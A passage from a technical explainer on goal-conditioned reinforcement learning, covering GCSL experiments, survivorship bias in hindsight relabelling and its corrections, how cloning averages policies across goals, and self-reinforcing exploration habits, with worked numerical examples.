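| Pushing | Push a block around a 40 × 20 cm area with a robot arm | Much better than both |
| Lunar Lander | Bring a small rocket to a chosen spot | Slightly better than both |
| Door opening | Open a cabinet door to a given angle with a robot arm | Slightly worse than PPO |
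| Claw | Turn a valve with a nine-jointed robot hand | Much better than both |

Ghosh and colleagues put the door result down to exploration, which is less of a challenge there.

The measure may have favoured GCSL, because it matches what GCSL is trained to do. TD3-HER was trained to reach the goal as soon as possible, and each training attempt ended on arrival, so nothing in its training taught it to stay there. GCSL also chose from a grid of actions, while TD3-HER chose from a continuous range. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by giving TD3-HER a grid too. That helped only with door opening, where TD3-HER became competitive with GCSL.

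A test of how much tuning each method needs compared GCSL with TD3-HER under nine combinations of settings: hidden layers of 250, 500 or 1,000 units, and one, two or four training updates per environment step. GCSL's results were better and varied less across the nine. GCSL also has fewer settings to tune, since it has no value network, discount or slow-changing copies of its networks. However, the test varied only layer size and update frequency, which both methods share, and not the settings specific to TD3-HER.

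They then changed GCSL one part at a time:

- **Fixed data collection.** The agent acted at random throughout training instead of using its latest policy. It learned much more slowly, which supports the idea that repeated collection is there to produce better data.
- **On-policy data only.** The program kept just the latest 10,000 transitions. The agent still improved, but more slowly, so old attempts remain useful.
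- **Relabelling limited to three steps.** Goals could be at most three steps ahead, which leaves 144 of the 1,225 examples in a 50-step attempt. Performance fell. These were the examples least likely to contain a detour, so distant goals evidently taught the agent more than their detours cost it.
- **Remaining steps as an input.** Giving the policy h sped up learning on Lunar Lander but made pushing worse, where Ghosh and colleagues found that the agent explored poorly.

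In a last test, the agents started the pushing task with 200 demonstrations, each for a different goal. For GCSL, the researchers put the demonstrations in the replay buffer, and the agent improved faster than it had from scratch. TD3-HER needed more preparation, so they cloned the demonstrations to get a first policy, collected 200 more trajectories and trained a Q-value on all 400 before reinforcement learning began. Even so, TD3-HER hardly improved on the cloned policy. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that its Q-values were unstable and too optimistic. The demonstrations came from an agent trained with a shaped reward, so this test shows how well GCSL uses good data, but not where such data would come from.

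### Where new behaviour comes from

GCSL's training rule has no term that encourages the agent to try anything new. In the experiments, the agent acted at random for its first 10,000 steps (200 attempts). After that, it collected data *greedily*, always taking the most probable action under its policy.

Ghosh and colleagues say the method's main limitation is exploration, which relies mostly on the randomness of the policy. Greedy collection removes that randomness, so the agent's behaviour varies only because the commanded goals differ and the policy changes as it trains. If the first 200 attempts never move the block, nothing in the algorithm makes the agent touch it. Greedy collection also breaks the full-support condition of the second theorem, because it gives every action but one a probability of zero. The early random steps stay in the buffer, but they cover only what a random agent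 could reach. A later section explains how such early data can lock in an agent's habits.

### Later comparisons

GCSL's advantage over reinforcement learning has not held up against newer methods. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents from scratch on ten simulated tasks, including mazes for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They used contrastive learning (described in a later section) with much deeper networks than usual. Their method beat GCSL on all ten tasks and beat every other method they tried, including two versions of HER, on eight.

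Researchers also use the cloning step alone, on a fixed set of trajectories, and call this goal-conditioned behavioural cloning. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes it as the simplest goal-conditioned learner and treats it as a baseline. On *OGBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for goal-conditioned learners, it succeeded in 6% of attempts to move one cube with a robot arm, while a method based on Q-learning succeeded in 68%. With two cubes, the figures were 1% and 40%.

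One likely reason is that cloning cannot join trajectories. Suppose one recorded attempt runs from cell 0 to cell 5 and another from cell 5 to cell 10. Q-learning propagates the value of reaching cell 10 back through cell 5 to cell 0. Cloning has no example that starts on cell 0 with cell 10 as its goal, so it depends on the network to generalize. The ranking of methods varies by task. In a large maze for a simple point-like robot, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a success rate of 25% for plain cloning, compared with 48% for one value-based method and 7% for another.

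## How lucky outcomes distort relabelled data

Relabelling an attempt means giving it a goal that the agent turned out to reach. If where the agent ended up depended partly on luck, the relabelled copies for a given goal come mostly from lucky attempts. HER is especially exposed to this bias because it uses those copies to estimate how well each action works.

### A risky jump

Suppose an agent can reach goal G in two ways. A risky jump gets there in one step with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the attempt in a pit. A safe route takes two steps and always gets there. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount of 0.9, the jump is worth 0.1 and the safe route 0.9, so the agent should take the safe route.

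The agent tries the jump ten times and lands on G once. If HER trains only on relabelled copies, the nine failures become examples of how to reach the pit, and only the success is labelled G. Every copy of the jump labelled G then has a reward of 1, so the agent values the jump at 1.0. It therefore chooses the jump and reaches G 10% of the time, when another option would always reach it.

HER normally keeps the commanded goals too, which helps. If the commanded goal was G every time and k = 4, all ten tries stay in the buffer with goal G, and the successful one adds four relabelled copies.

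| Training data from ten jumps | Examples labelled G | Successes among them | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded goals only | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Relabelled copies only, k = 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Both, k = 4 | 14 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Both, k = 8 | 18 | 9 | 0.50 |

At 0.36, the agent takes the safe route after all. But it would still choose wrongly if the safe route took between 11 and 22 steps, because that route would be worth between 0.1 and 0.36.

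The bias grows when the agent has many goals. If it tries the jump equally often whatever its goal, and G is the commanded goal in a fraction c of the attempts, the estimate is

p(c + k) / (c + kp)

where p is the jump's true chance of success. With k = 4 and c = 1/20, this gives 0.9, level with the two-step route. An agent with more than twenty equally common goals would therefore jump.

GCSL does better in this example because it weights each action by how often it led to G. If the agent tries each option ten times, the jump accounts for one of eleven arrivals, so a cloned policy that ignores the number of steps left jumps about 9% of the time.

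### Why it matters when the goal is chosen

The case for relabelling was that the world responds in the same way whatever the agent's goal. That is true of a goal fixed before the step. A goal picked afterwards carries information about what happened. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call the result survivorship bias and derive its size from Bayes' rule. Leaving out the terms for the policy and the time remaining, the formula is

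p(s′|s,a,g) = p(s′|s,a) × p(g|s′) / p(g|s,a)

where g is the relabelled goal and p(g|s′) is the probability that HER picks g once the agent has moved to s′. For the jump, the apparent probability of landing on G is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. Schramm and colleagues argue that an earlier correction, bias-corrected HER, was wrong because its derivation assumed that the next state is independent of the relabelled goal.

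Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that this problem can be created in any environment with finitely many states by adding an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. In the corridor, this action would reach the commanded goal once in 21 tries. HER overestimates its value for every goal, because the goal in each relabelled copy is the state where the agent happened to land. In a test with a continuous version of this setup, the agent learned to take the freezing action every time.

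### Changing the rewards

An early proposal, *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), changes how much relabelled successes count. It multiplies the reward r by λ_r for commanded goals and by λ_h for relabelled ones, and sets the multipliers so that relabelled rewards are higher. With a reward of 1 for success, λ_h must be larger than λ_r. With a reward of −1 per step, λ_h must be smaller, so that each step carries a smaller penalty in the relabelled copy.

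This seems like the wrong way to correct for luck, but Lanka and Wu were addressing a different problem. They argue that HER treats the recorded action as one the policy would have chosen for the relabelled goal, which is often unlikely, and that a higher reward pushes the policy towards that action. In the jump example with k = 4, multipliers of 0.5 and 2 raise the jump's estimate from 0.36 to 0.61 and the safe route's from 0.9 to 1.53. The jump's estimate is still 40% of the safe route's, when the true figure is 11%.

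On two simulated robot-arm tasks, higher relabelled rewards sped up learning and lower ones slowed it down, although plain HER sometimes caught up. The starting positions and targets in those tasks were random, but the results of the arm's movements were not, so the experiments provide little evidence about lucky outcomes. The method adds almost no computation, but it adds two settings to tune, and its Q-values no longer measure the original reward.

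### Choosing goals without looking at the outcome

Blier and Ollivier remove the selection altogether. Their method, δ-DQN, makes two updates after a step from s to s′. With a table of values they are

q(s,a,g_s) ← q(s,a,g_s) + α

q(s,a,g) ← q(s,a,g) + α [ γ max_b q(s′,b,g) − q(s,a,g) ]

where α is the learning rate, g_s is the goal that state s achieves, and g is a goal drawn at random. The first update gives credit for the goal the agent is already at, so the program need not wait for a random goal to match the state. The second carries value back from s′ to s. Because the draw of g ignores the outcome, jumps into the pit count against the jump as often as they happen. If all goals are equally likely, q is the Q-value multiplied by the number of goals, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

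δ-DQN learned the task with the freezing action, where HER failed. But HER learned faster wherever it could learn at all, and δ-DQN failed at pushing an object with a robot arm, which HER manages. Blier and Ollivier put this down to noisy updates and to values that differ by orders of magnitude near the goal and far from it, which a neural network finds hard to fit. When Schramm and colleagues tried this kind of update, the values for goals just reached kept growing until a random goal happened to fall nearby, and then crashed.

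The all-goals network of Matthews and colleagues avoids the selection in another way, by updating on every transition for every goal. Ten jumps then give ten examples for G, one of them a success, so the estimate is 0.1. Matthews and colleagues did not test whether this contributed to their method's lead over HER in Craftax.

### Reweighting the examples

USHER keeps HER's relabelled goals and corrects their proportions. For a share u of the relabelled examples, the program draws the goal at random from all possible goals, and for the rest it picks a later state, as HER does. It then gives each example the weight

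W = p(g|s,a) / [ u p(g|s,a) + (1 − u) p(g|s′) ]

With u = 0.5, 55% of the jump examples for G are successes. Each success has a weight of 0.18 and each failure a weight of 2, so the weighted share of successes is 0.1, the true value.

The probabilities in W aren't known in advance, so the critic has to learn them as a second output. The critic also takes two goals as input, the one given to the policy and the one that determines the reward. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

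Extreme weights make training unstable, so Schramm and colleagues limit them. Performance was best with limits of roughly 0.77 and 1.3, which would leave the estimate for the jump at about 0.42. These limits therefore correct less of the bias than unlimited weights would in theory, although Schramm and colleagues found that looser limits left negligible bias in most environments.

USHER still did better than HER where luck mattered. In a driving task, an agent trained with HER learned to run a red light, while one trained with USHER waited. A simulated robot that threw a ball, with a 50% chance of wind, hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. A simulated wheeled robot with a fast but unreliable route succeeded nearly always with USHER and about half the time with HER. The physical robot, which replayed action sequences from the simulation, succeeded in 6 out of 10 trials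 with USHER and 4 out of 10 with HER, too few trials to show which method is better.

The proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task broke this assumption, because the wind stayed the same throughout an attempt and was not part of the state. USHER underestimated its reward there but still beat HER.

### Targets that span several steps

A related bias appears when HER looks more than one step ahead. A multi-step target adds up n recorded rewards before using an estimate:

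y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ Q(sₙ, π(sₙ,g), g)

Here π(sₙ,g) is the action that the current policy would take. Reward information reaches earlier steps faster this way, but the target also reflects later recorded actions, which may have been poor choices for g. In the corridor attempt described earlier, the agent stepped right from cell 0, then left, then right again. For goal 4, the three-step target for the first step is 0.59, although its true value is 0.73. The step left, rather than luck, makes this good action look worse than it is.

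Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in deterministic environments, deliberately excluding lucky outcomes. They distinguish "shooting" bias, which builds up on the way to the goal, from "shifting" bias, an error in the value of staying at the goal that spreads back to earlier states. To reduce shifting bias, they stop adding recorded rewards when the trajectory first reaches the goal. To reduce shooting bias, they give targets above the current estimate three times the weight of targets below it, because they reason that a high target probably reflects good later actions.

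With targets of seven or ten steps, their method had a higher success rate than HER on four of eight tasks and matched it on the other four. The extra weight on high targets hurt performance on the puck-sliding task, where it made the value estimates slightly too high. In the larger of two grid worlds, some runs ended above 95% success and others near 30%.

That weighting would be a poor choice in an environment with randomness, because a high target may only reflect luck. On the 14 examples of the jump, it would raise the estimate from 0.36 to 0.63.

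### Recent tests with randomness

*OGBench* includes a maze built to catch agents that mistake luck for skill. Entering a "black hole" sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "path mirage" for a route that looks reliable because a few lucky trajectories succeeded on it. Their method, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), looks for places where recorded trajectories diverge and plans a route between them. The cost of going from place i to place j is the average of

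max(0, d(k,g) − d(i,g))

over the places k that trajectories reached after j, where d is the distance to the goal. Unlucky continuations therefore count too.

These are success rates for a simulated four-legged robot trained on fixed data. The cloning figures are from *OGBench* and the rest are from Bae and colleagues.

| Method | Large maze | Maze of the same size with teleporters |
|---|---|---|
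| Goal-conditioned cloning | 24% | 26% |
| CRL (contrastive learning) | 83% | 53% |
| HIQL (learned values and intermediate goals) | 91% | 42% |
| QRL (learned distances) | 75% | 35% |
| TMD (learned distances, designed for randomness) | 82% | 27% |
| BGP | 90% | 90% |

A controlled test supports the view that randomness causes the drop. Bae and colleagues varied the number of teleporter entrances from zero to four, collecting new data the same way each time. HIQL's success rate fell sharply as the number rose, while BGP's barely changed. When they replaced BGP's cost with an ordinary learned distance, its average success rate on two sets of teleporter data fell from 91% to 44%.

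Relabelling is probably not the only cause of over-optimism. HIQL takes some of its training goals from later in the same trajectory, as HER does, but *OGBench* notes that HIQL and QRL also assume a deterministic environment, which makes them too optimistic in a random one. One drawback of BGP is that a single recorded dead end makes a route's cost infinite, so the planner would reject a route with a 1% risk of a dead end however slow the alternative.

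TMD's low score is surprising because Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) designed it to average over all possible next states. They proved in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* that it finds the best distances even in random environments if the data cover every state and action. That guarantee evidently did not extend to this maze, with neural networks and limited data.

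Selection by outcome can also occur without relabelling. Prioritized replay speeds up learning by drawing transitions with large prediction errors more often, which includes rare lucky outcomes because they produce large errors. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, use priorities to choose a state and action, then pick at random among the recorded outcomes of that pair. They tested this on five small video games with rare extreme rewards added, and it reduced the damage from those rewards in four of them.

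### Why deterministic tests hide the bias

Relabelling cannot favour lucky outcomes in a deterministic environment. The current state and action fully determine the next state, so knowing which goal the agent later reached cannot change the next state's probability. Blier and Ollivier proved that HER's updates are correct on average in any deterministic environment where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state.

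*OGBench* lists four earlier sets of tasks that researchers commonly used, including the robot-arm tasks that made HER well known, and none of them has random dynamics. Real environments nearly always have some randomness, if only because the agent cannot observe everything that matters. On three of the robot-arm tasks, USHER only matched HER, so a researcher who tested only on those would see USHER's extra computation but not its benefit.

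## How pooling data across goals pulls the policy toward common actions

Cloning can go wrong even when it counts lucky outcomes correctly. In the risky-jump example, the cloned policy jumped only about 9% of the time because the agent had tried the jump and the safe route equally often. If the agent had tried the jump 100 times and the safe route 10 times, each would have reached G ten times, and the clone would jump half the time, although the jump works no better than before. A clone's choices depend on how common each action is in the data as well as on how well it works. Since relabelling pools the attempts at every goal, an action that suits the most frequent goals becomes more likely for the other goals too.

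### What cloning computes

Eysenbach and colleagues analysed this effect for *outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning* (OCBC), the family of methods that clone actions given the outcome they led to. In GCSL the outcome is a state. Other OCBC methods use a total reward or a description in words.

As described earlier, a perfect clone gives action a its share of the recorded visits to state s that later led to goal g. Bayes' rule rewrites that share as

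π(a|s,g) = P(g|s,a) β(a|s) / P(g|s)

Here β(a|s) is the behaviour policy, meaning how often the agent took action a in state s, whatever its goal. P(g|s,a) is the probability that g becomes the relabelled goal after that action. P(g|s) is the same for every action, so it only makes the action probabilities add up to 1.

P(g|s,a) is also a Q-value. If the relabelled goal is always the last state of the attempt, it is the probability of ending at g after action a, which equals the expected reward when success earns 1. If the program instead picks relabelled goals from the whole future, with a discount that favours nearer states, it is a discounted Q-value. In both cases

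π(a|s,g) ∝ Q(s,a,g) β(a|s)

The odds between two actions are therefore the ratio of their Q-values multiplied by the ratio of their frequencies. An action with half the Q-value of another but ten times its frequency gets five times the probability.

### Averaging and reweighting

The behaviour policy is itself a mixture of the agent's policies for all its goals:

β(a|s) = Σ_g′ β(a|s,g′) p(g′|s)

where β(a|s,g′) is the old policy for goal g′, and p(g′|s) is the share of visits to s that the agent made while g′ was its commanded goal. One round of cloning thus amounts to two steps. It averages the old policies for all goals into a single policy, and then reweights that average by the Q-values for each goal.

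Reweighting never lowers the average Q-value. If E[·] is the average over actions drawn from β, the reweighted policy has an average Q-value of E[Q²]/E[Q], which is at least E[Q] because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. But this only guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as one that ignores the goal, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an apples-to-oranges comparison. The relevant comparison is with the old policy for g, and the new policy for g can be worse because averaging can lose more than reweighting recovers.

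### A two-action example

Suppose each attempt is a single step with two possible actions. Action 1 reaches goal G1 with probability 0.6 and goal G2 with probability 0.4. Action 2 always reaches G2. The agent starts with the best policy, which takes action 1 for G1 and action 2 for G2. The commanded goal is G1 in 90% of attempts.

The average policy therefore takes action 1 90% of the time. For G2, action 2 is 2.5 times as good as action 1, but action 1 is nine times as common. The odds after cloning are 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to 1 in favour of action 1. These are the results when every round uses unlimited new data from the latest policy:

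| Stage | Probability of action 2 for G2 | Success at G2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% |
| Round 1, averaging | 10% | 46% |
| Round 1, reweighting | 22% | 53% |
| Round 2, averaging | 2% | 41% |
| Round 2, reweighting | 5% | 43% |
| Many rounds | 0% | 40% |

When an agent takes action 2 less often for G2, that action also becomes rarer in the pooled data, so the next round of training reduces it further. Keeping the old attempts, as GCSL does, only slows the decline. With equal amounts of data from each round, success after two rounds is 48% instead of 43%, but it still tends to 40%.

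Success at G1 stays at 60%, the best possible, so the overall success rate falls only from 64% to 58%. Reporting only the overall rate would hide most of the drop in success at the rarer goal.

The imbalance between the goals worsens the problem but does not cause it. If both goals were equally common, the agent would end up taking action 2 for G2 a third of the time and succeeding in 60% of those attempts. Action 2 disappears if G2 is commanded in 40% of attempts or fewer.

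The error here comes from multiplying exact Q-values by β, whereas the previous section's bias came from wrong estimates of how well an action works.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved three negative results about cloning relabelled data:

- It can fail to find the best policy for a goal.
- It can produce a worse policy than the one that collected the data.
- Repeating it can lower the success rate in every round.

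The two-action example shows all three. More data or a larger network would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited data and perfect cloning. However, the results show only that such cases exist, not that they are common.

### Dividing by the average policy

To remove the averaging step, Eysenbach and colleagues proposed *normalised OCBC*. It trains the usual cloned policy π(a|s,g) and a second one, π_N(a|s), which clones the same actions without seeing the goal and so learns the average policy. The new policy is

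π_new(a|s,g) ∝ [ π(a|s,g) / π_N(a|s) ] β(a|s,g)

The ratio in brackets is proportional to the Q-value, by the formula for cloning, so the method reweights the old policy for the same goal, whereas plain cloning reweights the average over all goals. It needs no separate value network. To choose an action, the program draws several candidates from the old policy for that goal, computes the ratio for each, and picks one with probability proportional to its ratio.

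In the two-action example, the ratios for G2 after one round are 0.78/0.9 = 0.87 for action 1 and 0.22/0.1 = 2.17 for action 2. Action 2 again comes out 2.5 times as good. The starting policy always took action 2 for G2, so multiplying its probabilities by these ratios keeps action 2 at 100%, and the agent does no worse on G2 than before.

The method can also reverse a drop in probability caused by plain cloning. If a round of plain cloning has cut the probability of action 2 to 22%, each normalised round then multiplies the odds of action 2 by 2.5. Over five rounds, its probability rises to 41%, 63%, 81%, 92% and 96%, and success at G2 reaches 98%. But an action with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its ratio.

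Attempts with more than one step raise another difficulty. The ratio measures how well an action works if the agent then follows the average policy, when it will really follow its policy for g. A door that leads to g may look like a poor choice if the agent usually turned back there in pursuit of other goals. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a filter. The program relabels a trajectory with a new goal only if the policies for the old and new goals would have produced it with nearly equal probability, so that the ratio of the two probabilities lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With finitely many states, actions and goals, and perfect cloning, the final policy then falls short of the best by at most

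2γε / (1 − γ)²

The guarantee is weak in practice. For γ = 0.9 the limit is 180ε, and the best possible return is 1, so the limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.006. Such a strict filter would discard most attempts unless the policies for different goals were almost identical. The main experiments used no filter. Eysenbach and colleagues expected strict filtering to hurt performance by shrinking the dataset, but it did not in a separate test on a navigation task.

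If only one goal matters, a simpler way to avoid averaging is to always command that goal. β is then the policy for that goal alone, and repeated cloning with exact updates leads to the best policy for it. If G2 is always commanded in the two-action example, each round of ordinary cloning multiplies the odds of action 2 by 2.5, just as normalisation does.

### How the lower bound can rise while success falls

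These failures seem to conflict with the first theorem Ghosh and colleagues proved for GCSL. They showed that the success rate is at least the cloning score, minus a penalty for changing the policy, plus a constant. Cloning raises the score, so it might seem that success should rise too.

The two-action example shows why it need not. With one step per attempt, the penalty is zero. The constant depends on the policy that collected the data, and here a valid value is 0.64, that policy's overall success rate. In 36% of attempts, the agent aimed for G1 with action 1 and landed on G2. Relabelling turns these misses into examples of action 1 for G2, which the starting policy never takes for that goal. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the starting policy's cloning score and the lower bound on its success are both minus infinity.

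Cloning raises the score to −0.24 and the bound to 0.64 − 0.24 = 0.40, but the true success rate falls from 0.64 to 0.59. The theorem still holds because 0.59 is greater than 0.40.

A rising bound would guarantee improvement if it started at the old policy's true success rate. In the example, a score that counts only the attempts that reached their commanded goal meets this condition, because its bound for the starting policy is exactly 0.64. Adding the relabelled misses puts the bound below the true value, so the success rate can fall even while the bound rises. The gap is wide in the example because misses are frequent and reach G2 by action 1, while every hit on G2 uses action 2.

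Training only on the hits would therefore solve the problem in theory. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) show that this turns the algorithm into *reward-weighted regression*, an older method whose update multiplies each goal's own policy by its Q-values. Given unlimited data and no neural network error, that method converges to the best policy. But it learns more slowly because it discards every miss, which early in training means almost every attempt.

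### When averaging is harmless or useful

Averaging only mixes policies that the agent used in the same state. If attempts at different goals pass through different states, p(g′|s) is zero for all but one goal in each state, and averaging changes nothing. If the goals require similar actions, pooling helps because each goal's policy is estimated from more examples, which reduces noise. For example, an agent that crosses a long hallway to reach any of several rooms can use all its hallway data to learn the policy for each room.

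Pooling data harms the policy when different goals require different actions in the same state. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this to be more likely when starting positions and goals vary widely and when the environment is random.

The randomness matters because it can leave worse actions with Q-values above zero. In a deterministic environment, if the policy takes the number of remaining steps as an input, an action from which the agent cannot reach the goal on time has a Q-value of zero. Cloning therefore gives that action zero probability, however common it was in the data. Every remaining action can still lead to the goal with certainty if the agent continues correctly, so the policy may favour common actions over rare ones, but only among equally good actions.

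If speed matters and the policy does not take the number of remaining steps into account, it can favor common actions over faster ones even in a deterministic environment. Suppose a five-step route and a ten-step route both lead to g. With a discount of 0.9, the longer route is worth 59% as much as the shorter one. If the longer route is nine times as common because it also passes other popular goals, the clone chooses it about five times as often as the shorter one.

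### How far from deterministic is too far

In 2022, Štrupl and colleagues derived the same combination of an average policy and an average Q-value for *upside-down reinforcement learning*. This method uses supervised learning to train a policy to follow commands such as "reach this goal in h steps", and GCSL is a special case of it. Their average also pools attempts with different numbers of steps left, which is a second way that cloning mixes policies that ought to differ.

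They used the formula to rule out convergence to the best policy in a wide class of random environments. Suppose the agent has one step left, two goals have different best actions, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. With one step left, the Q-values depend only on the environment, so training cannot change them. To choose the best action for either goal almost every time, the clone would need an average policy that overwhelmingly favours that action. Both goals share the same average policy, which cannot overwhelmingly favour two different actions.

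Štrupl and colleagues acknowledge that this proof does not cover every failure. It does not apply to the two-action example, because action 2 has no chance of reaching G1.

In their two-state example above, each action led to its own state with probability 0.6. If that probability is α instead, one round of cloning changes the success rate from α, the best possible, to α² + (1 − α)². At α = 0.95, the rate falls from 95% to 90.5%. The largest loss is at α = 0.75, where it falls from 75% to 62.5%. There is no loss at α = 1, where actions fully determine the outcome, or at α = 0.5, where they have no effect on it.

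Their 2025 guarantee, described earlier, covers nearly deterministic environments after a fixed number of rounds. It relies on the success rate there changing smoothly with the environment's probabilities. In some random environments where certain outcomes are impossible, making those outcomes even slightly possible can change the success rate abruptly. Where every outcome has some probability, the success rate after a fixed number of rounds has no such jumps, but the policy may still be far from the best.

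The proof for infinitely many rounds relies on extra conditions, including that attempts sometimes start from every relevant combination of state, goal and remaining steps. The version that mixes in random actions does not need this condition. However, more random actions keep the policy further from the best one, while fewer require the environment to be closer to deterministic for the guarantee to apply. The whole analysis assumes that each round uses only new data, so it does not directly describe GCSL, which keeps a buffer of old attempts.

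### Does it happen in practice?

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested *bandit* problems, which have a single state and one action per attempt. Averaging does the most harm there, because every goal shares the same state. In their first example, where the action was a point on a line and the two tasks were equally common, one round of OCBC lowered the reward by about 13%. In another, with three actions and three tasks, repeated cloning found the best policy for one task but left the policies for the other two worse than they started. Normalised OCBC found the best policy for all three.

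A small navigation task tested whether the problem remains when the agent moves through many states. It had two goals, one commanded nine times as often as the other. With exact updates, both methods learned nearly the best route to the common goal, but only normalised OCBC did so for the rare one. The cloned policy for the rare goal was skewed towards actions that led to the common goal, as the analysis predicts.

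The larger tests used GCSL's own benchmark tasks, with five training runs per experiment. These are the median improvements from adding normalisation to GCSL:

| Version of the tasks | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Original | 3% |
| Skewed actions | 149% |
| Skewed goals | 62% |

The 3% gain is negligible. The original tasks sample goals uniformly, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this may make the benchmarks accidentally easy for cloning, because in real problems the data is rarely so evenly distributed.

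The 149% figure comes from a test on a fixed dataset, which the researchers collected with a trained GCSL policy that took its preferred action only 5% of the time and a random other action the rest of the time. The result shows that dividing by the average policy helps a great deal when most recorded actions are poor. It is weaker evidence about GCSL in normal use, where the agent collects its own data and mostly takes its preferred actions.

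The test with skewed goals is closer to normal use, because the agent collected its own data. In door opening, the goals came from only half the usual range of angles. In pushing, the target for the robot's hand was always the same as the target for the object. The agents were also tested on these narrower sets of goals, so the 62% gain does not come only from better performance on goals that were rare in training. But none of these changes reproduced the nine-to-one imbalance of the navigation task, and the benchmark results do not separate common goals from rare ones.

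### Adjusting the correction after training

A later method uses the same two policies in a different way. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, introduced CFGRL, which starts from the average policy and raises the ratio to a chosen power w:

π_w(a|s,g) ∝ β(a|s) [ π(a|s,g) / β(a|s) ]^w

With w = 1 this is ordinary goal-conditioned cloning. A larger w gives the Q-values more influence relative to how common each action was. For G2 in the two-action example, the probability of action 2 rises from 22% at w = 1 to 41% at w = 2 and 81% at w = 4. In this example, raising w by one has the same effect as a round of normalised OCBC, but requires no new data.

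CFGRL learns both policies with one *diffusion* network, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. During training, the program hides the goal from the network 10% of the time, so the network also learns the average policy. The user can then try different values of w without retraining.

Frans and colleagues report that CFGRL reliably beat goal-conditioned cloning on fixed datasets, in some cases doubling the success rate. In some tasks, the agent saw only images. These gains suggest that ordinary cloning often stays too close to the average behaviour in its data. The theory guarantees improvement only over the average policy, though, and performance eventually drops as w increases because the policy moves too far from the recorded behaviour.

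### Labelling some outcomes as failures

GCSL treats every state as a success for some goal. Eysenbach and colleagues asked whether it would be better to label some outcomes as failures for all goals. If the agent is never commanded to fail, it never uses the policy for failing, so labelling an example this way has the same effect as discarding it.

One experiment tested this in a one-dimensional grid where the agent had to learn to move far to the left or far to the right. One version labelled every state except the start as a success for "left" or "right". The other labelled only the outermost states as successes and the rest as failures. With little data, the failure labels made the policy worse because too few successful examples remained. With a lot of data, they made it better because the remaining examples came from attempts that had gone a long way in the right direction.

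The choice trades off *bias*, which is systematic error, against *variance*, which is random error from having too few examples. Using every attempt keeps variance low but includes many mediocre examples. A designer can therefore discard more attempts as the dataset grows. Every commanded goal also adds its policy to the average. Eysenbach and colleagues advise choosing these goals so that the average policy is a good starting point for the goals the agent needs to learn.

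## How an agent's early habits reinforce themselves

Choosing the commanded goals carefully helps only if the agent behaves differently when its goal changes. An agent with a strong habit goes to the same few places whatever its goal, so relabelling produces training examples for reaching those places and almost none for reaching others.

### Round the loop

Suppose the agent in the corridor has a habit of stepping right, and its commanded goal is cell −6.

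1. The policy favours "right" for every goal, so the agent walks right.
2. The trajectory passes through cells to the right of the start.
3. Relabelling turns those cells into goals.
4. Cloning makes "right" more likely for those goals.
5. The network has no example of a step left, so the simplest rule that fits its data is to step right whatever the goal. The next time the goal is cell −6, the agent walks right again, with a stronger habit.

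Every example in this loop is valid, since stepping right is the way to reach the cells on the right. The harm comes in step 5, when the network applies what it learned to goals it has no examples for. The same loop can also help, since it produces HER's automatic curriculum.

A perfect clone chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the recorded visits that led to the goal. In the averaging fault, such visits exist, but common actions make up too large a share of them, and more data does not help. A strong habit causes a different fault. No recorded visit led to cell −6, so each share is zero divided by zero, and the data do not determine the network's output. Normalised OCBC, which divides the cloned policy by the average one, cannot correct these undefined shares.

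### A walker that rarely steps left

The relabelling method affects how quickly examples disappear. Suppose a walker starts on cell 0 and takes ten steps, each going left with probability 0.05 and right otherwise. It ends up left of cell 0 only if it steps left at least six times, which happens about once in 363,000 attempts, compared with 38% of attempts for an unbiased walker. A program that relabels only with the final state will therefore almost never record a goal to the left of cell 0.

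GCSL also relabels shorter segments, which helps a great deal. About 50 of every 1,000 attempts begin with a step left, and each of these gives an example of how to get from cell 0 to cell −1. Later steps left give similar examples for other cells. A thousand attempts contain 55,000 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and these are the expected numbers with a goal to the left of the agent's current cell:

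| Position of the relabelled goal | Expected examples |
|---|---|
| One cell to the left | 565 |
| Two cells to the left | 26 |
| Three or more cells to the left | 1 |

These examples are few but accurate. When the goal is one cell to the left, the action in about 96% of them is a step left, although the walker steps left only 5% of the time overall. If the network generalizes from near goals to distant ones, the agent can lose its habit. Otherwise, it has about one example per thousand attempts to learn from.

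A greedy policy removes even these examples, because the walker then steps right every time. None of its attempts produces an example with a goal to the left, however many it makes.

The guarantees for deterministic environments do not capture this difficulty. In the 2025 analysis by Štrupl and colleagues, whether the starting policy steps left with probability 0.5 or 0.05 makes no difference, because they assume unlimited data, which would include the one attempt in 363,000. A real training run may end long before that attempt occurs.

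### A policy corrupted before training

Zhang and colleagues tested the fault directly by giving an agent a bad habit. The agent moves around a square map whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and can step up, down, left or right, or stay put. Before training, the researchers applied ten gradient steps that made "right" more likely. They then trained six methods, with five random seeds each:

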